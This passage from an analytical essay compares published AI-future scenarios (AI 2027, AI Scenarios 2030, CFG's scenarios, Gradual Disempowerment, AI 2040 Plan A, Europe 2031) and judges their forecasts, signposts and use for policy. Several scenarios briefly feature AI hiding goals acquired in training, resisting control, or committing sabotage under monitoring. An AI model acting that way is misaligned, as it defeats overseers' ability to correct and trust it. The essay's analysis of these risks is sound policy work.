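Reality's lead over the scenario is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 3. If AI still accounted for 80% of the speed-up, it would contribute a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4. At the low end, reality would probably be behind the scenario, in which AI already speeds up software research by 1.5 times in early 2026. METR's calculation also gave 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone but only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier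 scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) inferred that the private case was stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

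The November figure of "five months ahead" also can't be compared directly with 65% and 70–90%, because it covers one quantity at one company, while the earlier figures combined many predictions. In August, AI's effect on research was much further behind the scenario than the other measures were, partly because the writers had lowered their estimate of where it stood when the story began. Three months later, a related measure was ahead of the scenario. Progress may have accelerated that sharply, but the reversal also suggests that nobody could measure this effect well in August, and perhaps not in November either.

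Even with the most aggressive settings, the project's model had put the probability of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues mainly concluded that the model was wrong. A result that seemed so unlikely is also a reason to check the measurement, though Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

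### How the writers' forecasts changed

Two of the writers have published forecasts throughout. Both moved them later during 2025 and earlier during 2026.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 |
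| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The dates before November are medians, so each forecaster thought the event was as likely to come before the date as after it. In November the forecasters and their co-authors said only that the superhuman researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

The milestones also changed, which obscures how far some forecasts moved. An *automated coder* is an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human programmers, a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder. A *superhuman AI researcher* is a higher bar, because the company would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers. Between April and November 2026, Lifland's forecast therefore moved by more than the three years shown in the table.

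AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the first shortening. METR's time horizons were growing faster than the writers had expected, and businesses were rapidly adopting coding agents. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one year, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. That cut was a judgement about one model, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of it was based on evidence.

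In August the project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. It had tried three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI helped programmers, and they gave similar dates. The project found this somewhat reassuring but admitted that it might have been subconsciously biased when choosing the inputs. Less than three months later, it moved its forecasts much earlier because of METR's report, giving a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

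Good forecasters change their forecasts when they get new evidence, and the AI 2027 team published its changes in both directions. But a reader who planned around the team's dates would have had to revise the plan at least twice in 18 months. A government would do better to make one plan for AI arriving in 2027 and another for it arriving in 2032.

### Readers and the year in the title

Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote several drafts to make the story more engaging. Lifland thinks a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument. He says the response was at about the 90th percentile of what the team had expected. *Checking in on AI-2027* recalls the scenario as the first thing that "viscerally conveyed" how urgent the dangers might be.

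The story's emotional force also brought it scrutiny, without which its faulty graph might still be there. titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but examined the code after the scenario kept spreading and a video about it drew millions of views.

The title misled some readers, who took 2027 for the writers' median date for the takeoff. According to Lifland, the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but Kokotajlo had moved that median later by the time of publication. By then 2027 was only about the most likely single year. The most likely year and the median can be far apart when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 45% to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and the chance of a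 takeoff by the end of 2027 is 23%, not the 50% that readers would assume if they took 2027 for the median.

The project added a note explaining this to the website on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Lifland said the title led people to focus on dates more than the team had expected. He was also disappointed that readers wrote so few good alternative scenarios, despite the offer of prizes.

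### Looking for a decision

*AI 2027* doesn't name a decision-maker or a deadline outside the story, so readers have to supply their own. It could help an AI company's board decide which signs of sabotage would make it stop training a model, or how much to spend protecting models from theft before those models can automate research. It is less useful for judging whether a slowdown would work, since the hopeful ending relies on luck. The project left its recommendations for a later scenario, *AI 2040*.

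Vice President JD Vance told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. When asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The committee in the story faces a similar dilemma, but Vance didn't mention any policy that the scenario had changed.

Laws, budgets or company decisions attributed to *AI 2027* are hard to find. It could have influenced some without leaving a public record, and officials rarely credit one source. Its writers called in November for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecasts behind that call.

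The decisions people link to the scenario are mostly private. Lifland says some people have taken up work on AI safety because of it, and titotal complained of seeing readers base life decisions on the timelines model. One defender of the forecast replied that saving less for a few years or putting off having children was a fair hedge against AI arriving early. Whether it is a fair hedge depends a good deal on the odds. A couple who would wait if the chance of a takeoff by the end of 2027 were 50% might not wait at 23%, so the confusion over the title could have changed their decision.

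## Other published AI scenarios judged against the criteria

*AI 2027* does not specify what governments could use it for. Five other works have clearer purposes, and judging them all as forecasts would be unfair.

### AI Scenarios 2030

GO-Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* so that British departments could test their policies against the same five futures. It scored each future from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. These include job losses from AI and access to the best AI, where a high score means that many companies and countries have it.

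| Future | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI causes less disruption than people expected. Open Frontier has equally modest AI, but anyone can download models nearly as good as the best, and criminals use them for hacking campaigns that last for weeks. In Augmented Growth, the most hopeful future, dangerous incidents have led allied countries to agree on safety standards, and most people keep their jobs. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most of the AI, many office workers lose their jobs, and much of the profit leaves Britain. In Take-Off, the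 best AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task from 2029 onwards while hiding goals it acquired in training.

None of the futures includes a new response from the British government. This makes them less reliable as predictions but more useful for testing policies, because a department can add its own policy and see what difference it makes. The set therefore does best on decision relevance, although each department has to supply the decision.

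Only one of the futures has AI that surpasses experts at almost everything, and it also has the worst scores for security and cooperation. A department therefore can't use the set to explore what would happen if such AI stayed under control, and a reader might conclude that controlling it is impossible. The bottom of the capability scale describes AI in 2030 that can't make breakthroughs by itself, but AI had already done so in mathematics by the end of 2026.

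The GO-Science scenarios are weakest on signposts. GO-Science advises officials to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would have to measure, but it leaves the answers to them. The scenarios do contain good details that could be turned into signposts. In Transformation Economy, the models that anyone can download are about 18 months behind the best ones, while in Open Frontier the gap has narrowed sharply. A department could decide now that a gap of less than four months at the end of 2028 would point to Open Frontier, and a gap of more than a year to Transformation Economy.

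According to GO-Science, departments across government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them. Its detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, where officials assumed that AI would be highly capable, kept the last three futures in the table and extended each one to a later date. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators and other experts to check whether the results were believable. The account explains the method but doesn't name any policy that the exercise changed, so it is evidence that officials used the scenarios, but not that the scenarios made a difference.

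The department's choice of futures could matter a good deal for a decision like the £40 million hospital fallback. By assuming very capable AI, it dropped Open Frontier, where attackers generally outpace defenders, whereas in Augmented Growth defences stop most large attacks. A future with weaker AI may therefore be more dangerous for hospital computers than one with stronger AI. A ministry could use Open Frontier to test whether wards could cope using paper records if attacks came every few months. GO-Science gives no likelihoods, so the ministry couldn't decide on the purchase from this test alone.

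### CFG's ten endings

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), came closer to supplying signposts. It offers policymakers five scenarios that differ in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one developer dominates. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits, and in Big AI, a few companies control the market. Arms Race follows the rivalry between the United States and China, and Diplomacy follows the international response to a serious incident. In Takeoff, AI fully automates its own research. Each scenario splits into two endings.

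Plateau has two endings, which diverge after a fictional company called FrontierAI trains an enormous model in 2027. In one, the model disappoints, investors leave and society has time to adapt. In the other, the model succeeds, and a rival soon releases a comparable one for anyone to download, with safeguards against tampering. By December researchers have removed the safeguards without making the model any worse, and hackers use it to attack shops, delivery networks and town governments. A reader can examine each of these steps.

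CFG bases its stories on nine factors, which it defines in measurable terms. For instance, powerful open models exist once anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ calculations. CFG also estimates how AI would score each year on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that *AI 2027*'s forecasters used. The best score in 2024 was 0.75. It rises by at most about 0.1 a year in the slower scenarios and by about 0.2 or more in the faster ones. In Takeoff, one of the faster scenarios, it reaches 1.21 by the end of 2025.

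The actual score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, which counts against the slower scenarios. So does AI's rapid improvement through 2026, when progress flattens out in Plateau. CFG meant its numbers only as illustrations, but they are better signposts than most numbers in serious forecasts because they differ between scenarios. Its other yearly estimate, the size of the largest training run, is less helpful. In the first year, the largest run grows 2.5 times in Plateau and 3.5 times in Takeoff. Outsiders have to guess how much computing power a company used, so they can't reliably detect a difference that small.

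CFG's method for choosing scenarios is less convincing. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations, and CFG's four stated exclusions would leave 210. CFG then reduced these to about ten, mainly by judging which were different and important enough. One exclusion removed futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse. CFG excluded these because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought them unlikely. A government deciding whether to ban such models would therefore see only the futures in which they do great harm.

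CFG defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, but explains another exclusion as if a narrow lead meant at least a year. Under the stated definition, that exclusion also removes any future in which a Chinese company is more than a year ahead of everyone else and no treaty exists. Such a future may be unlikely, but a European government would want to know that nobody had considered it.

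CFG chose not to give likelihoods, yet it calls scenarios without disruption unlikely in its summary of themes. The evidence it cites, such as companies that hire people only for work AI can't do, gives the claim some support. All ten endings are disruptive, but the team selected them, so they aren't evidence for the claim.

Unlike GO-Science, CFG has published a list of policies it chose with the help of its scenarios. For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, evaluators rated more than 40 options for Europe and kept 20 that seemed to do well in all five scenarios. CFG considers six of these very urgent, including AI-powered cyber defence and research into making open models harder to misuse. In the second ending of Plateau, the safeguards fail within months, which suggests why a government might want both.

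Choosing policies that work in every future is sensible, but it can select ones that officials would favour without any scenario. The first option on the list is a common European capital market, which economists had recommended for other reasons, so the scenarios added little to that choice by the strict test of decision relevance. They matter more for an unusual option, such as building equipment to verify agreements between the United States and China. This equipment would be most useful in the Diplomacy scenario, and a government that expected only an arms race might never think of building it.

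### Gradual Disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues published in January 2025, has no decisive event, such as a breakthrough or an attack, to give it obvious steps. They wrote it to persuade researchers and governments that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever seized power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. As AI takes over this work, institutions need people less. A government that raises most of its money from AI companies has less to fear from unhappy workers, and a company that insists on human decisions loses business to faster rivals. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in others, because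 companies that grow rich on AI can pay for lobbying and influence what people read.

A process like this can be causally specific without having a turning point. Doctors can attribute a smoker's cancer to smoking without identifying the cigarette that caused it. The scenario has to state the mechanism that keeps operating, and this one does. AI replaces people, so institutions need people less and then serve them less well. The last step is the hardest to establish. It has some support from governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes, which are often less accountable to their citizens. But Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, so strong institutions can apparently survive the loss of a need that helped to sustain them.

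GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario includes a similar drift. People still approve the most important decisions but override AI less and less often, while wage tax revenue falls and welfare costs rise. GO-Science thinks people would probably continue to lose influence after 2030 even if the AI systems stayed secure. The dated story makes the process easier to picture but doesn't make the last part of the mechanism any more certain.

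Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital, how much of the culture people consume comes from AI, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. These measures could show that AI is replacing people, but they are less useful for judging whether institutions serve people worse as a result. For example, AI's share of output would also rise in a future where everybody lived well on the proceeds.

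A better signpost would test the doubtful part of the scenario. Researchers could list 30 countries now and check in 2032 whether those that by then relied least on taxing wages had also cut schools and healthcare the most. If a reader gives the scenario a 10% chance, and this pattern is 50% likely with disempowerment and 15% likely without it, finding the pattern would raise the reader's estimate to 27%. A large rise in AI's share of output would raise the estimate from 10% to only 11.7%, if that rise is 95% likely with disempowerment and 80% likely without it.

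Sceptics reply that people could use AI to prevent this. If AI advisers did what their users wanted, they would detect that voters or shareholders were losing influence and suggest a remedy. This is a good objection to any version of the scenario in which nobody notices the problem. It is weaker against the argument about competition, because an adviser can warn a manager about the trend but can't stop the manager's rivals from cutting people out of decisions.

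Another reply is that slow change gives voters time to correct it. Defenders of the scenario can answer that AI would weaken elections too, but this makes the scenario hard to refute, because they can treat voters' failure to reverse the trend as confirmation and dismiss any success by saying the trend hadn't gone far enough. Defenders should therefore say in advance what success would count against the scenario. They could, for example, count it as evidence against the scenario if, by 2035, several large democracies have passed laws reserving certain decisions for people and have enforced them even though their companies lost business as a result.

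The scenario is internally coherent, since everyone in it acts from ordinary motives, but it gives no date by which it could be proved wrong. A finance ministry could still use it when deciding how to replace falling taxes on wages. Protecting the tax base against job losses is one of CFG's 20 options, and Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing the revenue from AI. But a government that relied on such a tax would need its workers even less. The ministry might therefore prefer to give citizens shares in the AI companies, so that some of the money reached people before it reached the government.

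### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than expects. In the scenario, called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the change should take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one.

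Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains its steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of new AI chips and track down the existing ones (98.5% of them, by the project's estimate). They move these chips to data centres that both sides can inspect. In the early 2030s they let AI improve up to a shared limit, which they raise together until the middle of the decade, when they stop at systems about as capable as the cleverest people. These systems work out how to make more powerful AI safe while guards and other AIs watch them. Around 2040, once both governments trust the results, they give AI the final say over things such as nuclear weapons.

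Plan A does best on causal specificity. It even explains its timetable. Going too fast would leave no time to make AI safe, but a 50-year delay would probably fail too, because the agreement might collapse, a country might build something dangerous with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, or ordinary computers might become powerful enough to train dangerous AI.

Its treatment of the United States is much weaker. As Alexander puts it, America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries follow their own interests. It's fair to assume that the person being advised will take the advice, but an American president doesn't control everything the plan needs. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts can intervene and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.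 An agreement that began in 2030 would also have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036.

China has a believable reason to sign. It shares some of America's fears, and because it is behind, enforced parity would benefit it. Friedman replies that Washington would be least likely to accept the terms that would attract China, such as access to American research and time to catch up. Beijing would see terms that protected the American lead as containment. Chinese leaders might also fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled.

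Friedman seems right that inspections can make an acceptable bargain safer but can't create one that either side doesn't want. An acceptable bargain depends on American leaders coming to fear uncontrolled AI more than losing their lead, which Plan A assumes will happen.

A country could also sign the agreement and cheat. The AI Futures Project puts a secret project's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader objected that China would gain from slowing America down even if the secret project failed. That is true as long as nobody discovers the project. If its discovery ended the agreement, China would lose the protection that made signing attractive, so the incentive to cheat depends heavily on how likely inspectors are to find the project.

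The agreement may be more likely to break down than to be cheated on successfully. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the people who worked on the plan, calls breakdown the bigger and more underrated risk. According to Friedman, the authors give their plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a collapse could start a race far faster than the one the plan was meant to prevent. To deter this, the plan would leave each side able to destroy the other's data centres.

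Whether the plan is worth the risk depends on how likely a reader thinks catastrophe is without it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the agreement lasts and 50% if it collapses. With a 48% chance of collapse, the overall risk is (0.52 × 5%) + (0.48 × 50%), or 26.6%. Someone who expects a 90% chance of catastrophe without the plan should welcome it, but someone who expects 10% should reject it, even if they agree on every detail of how the inspections would work.

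The plan may also have run short of time. Under it, the agreement doesn't need to be fully in place until around 2030, and Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to prepare. Friedman reports that the project's own assessment found core parts of this work not started or not on track. By November the same group thought an AI better than the best human researchers was likely in 2027. A reader of Astral Codex Ten had already complained that the plan doesn't explain how it should change with the pace of progress, which signposts would roughly have done.

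Plan A's intended audience is unclear. One reader doubted that politicians would take it seriously, and another guessed that their staff would read it. hardlyworking1 wrote a shorter version, *Executive summary*, because some people who should read the original would find it too long and inaccessible. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects most people to discuss only a few points, such as slowing down and making a deal with China.

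The plan was written with officials in mind. Alexander says a discussion of how to divide up the galaxies was moved out of the main text to avoid putting off policymakers in Washington. He also likens the plan to a minimum standard, because people can ask whether a politician's proposal leads to an outcome as good. That is a reasonable use for a long document, but an official who has to settle a budget needs something narrower.

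Verification research, the part of Plan A that would take longest to prepare, would be a good place to start. A science ministry could decide this year whether to pay for equipment that shows what a data centre is doing without revealing its secrets, and it wouldn't have to believe in Plan A to do so. Friedman thinks the grand bargain is unrealistic but still considers the research a sensible investment, because smaller agreements would need it too.

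### Europe 2031

*Europe 2031* (2026) is clearly aimed at European leaders. A small group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote it to spur them to act. Published on 11 June, it runs to about 18,000 words, according to Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*.

The story begins with real events, including the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and the 2025 Paris AI summit, which its writers think led Europe to underestimate AI. The fictional part starts in August 2026. In 2027, criminals use a freely available model to launch a wave of ransomware attacks. In 2029, the United States rations its best AI by country, and most of Europe loses half its share of American computing power. In 2030, the leading American AI company buys up failing European carmakers. In 2031, the White House demands control of ASML,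 the Dutch company whose machines the AI race depends on. Europe can become an American protectorate, turn to China or decline alone.

*Europe 2031* does best on decision relevance. It has an identifiable audience and five recommendations, from building far more computing capacity to forming a coalition with countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. One part of the scenario also bears on whether critical public services should use only European AI, which France and Germany propose in the story. Organisations that switched early have weaker defences than those using American systems, so they suffer most when ransomware arrives.

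A government considering such a rule could test this step fairly cheaply by having security testers attack copies of the same hospital network, some with European defences and some with American ones. But the result wouldn't settle the decision, because in the 2029 chapter dependence on American AI hurts Europe. A minister would reject the rule after reading only the first of these chapters, but might support it after reading only the second. The scenario proposes letting American companies build data centres in Europe on condition that they guarantee access. That would help only if the guarantee held when Washington began rationing, and the story gives little reason to think it would.

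The writers admit in their notes on the scenario that they almost certainly got some things wrong and that the exact dates and events "are not the point". This is fair for a warning, but it makes the story hard to refute. They could have chosen a few important events, such as American rationing by the end of 2029, and explained how their advice would change if these didn't happen.

The real events at the beginning may make the rest more convincing than it should be, because readers have already agreed with much of the story by the time the invented part starts. An accurate account of 2025 shows that the writers know European politics, but it is only weak evidence about what will happen in 2031.

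They wanted readers to feel the danger as well as understand it, so they told the story through two fictional characters and had the journalist Tom Chivers turn it into a novella. They also gave readers something to do, which research on fear appeals suggests is wise. They say they didn't offer a positive vision of what AI could do for Europe, though they think voters will need one before accepting years of disruption.

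The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that the story went viral and became the talk of Brussels technology circles. That shows it reached people in the right city, but doesn't show that it changed a budget. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, found the storytelling compelling and shared its sense of urgency. The title's distinction between a bet and a forecast matters because somebody can agree that Europe is falling behind and still doubt that huge investment in computing is the best response.

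*Europe 2031: a response and call for open-ended inquiry* makes a more political criticism. It argues that American companies and officials already use Europe's weakness to press for looser regulation. A story about that weakness might help them, whatever its writers intended. The writers say they strongly support the EU's Code of Practice for AI, so the criticism applies more to how others may use the story than to what it recommends.

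Some of the writers have invested in European AI companies, which could benefit from the spending they propose. They say they took no money from the AI industry and have no profit motive. Their proposals may still be right, but a government should get its cost estimates from somebody else.

### The works compared

These works are less independent than they look. Daan Juijn helped write both CFG's scenarios and *Europe 2031*. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project advised CFG, and two other experts advised both CFG and GO-Science. GO-Science's Take-Off also includes a leaked memo about an AI resisting control, as *AI 2027* does. If the same event appears in several of the works, a reader shouldn't count each appearance as separate evidence that it will happen.

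| Work | Internal coherence | Causal specificity | Decision relevance | Signposts | Emotional force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Good, but very capable AI is always unsafe | Moderate; brief accounts of each future | Strong for testing policies | Weak; users choose their own | Low |
| CFG's scenarios | Mixed; some definitions conflict | Good within each ending | Good; CFG used them to choose 20 policies | Good; measurable factors and yearly figures | Moderate |
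| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Strong; ordinary motives throughout | Moderate; a clear mechanism with one doubtful part | Moderate; useful for tax policy | Weak; measures but no deadline | Low |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Weak on American politics | Strong | Good for verification research, weak for most officials | Weak; little on how to adapt | Moderate; mostly hope |
| *Europe 2031* | Mixed; two chapters pull one decision in opposite directions | Good | Strong; clear audience and five recommendations | Weak; dates "are not the point" | High |
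| *AI 2027* | Good until the endings | Very strong | Weak; no decision named | Very strong; its writers have checked them three times | High |

The works with the best signposts are not the ones most useful for decisions. *AI 2027* has dozens of predictions that readers can check but no decision that depends on them, while *Europe 2031* and *AI Scenarios 2030* have users with decisions to make but give them little to watch for. CFG has both, but it recommends policies that should work in every future, so a government following its advice wouldn't need to know which future was coming. None of the six specifies that a named official should take a particular action if a certain measurement passes a certain level by a certain date. Sets of futures and single stories also have different weaknesses. Somebody has to decide which futures a set includes, and a department can then drop the one it most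 needs, as the health department may have done with Open Frontier. A single story can examine its one future more closely, but there is also more temptation to add whatever the plot needs, whether a wise American president or a Europe that fails every test.
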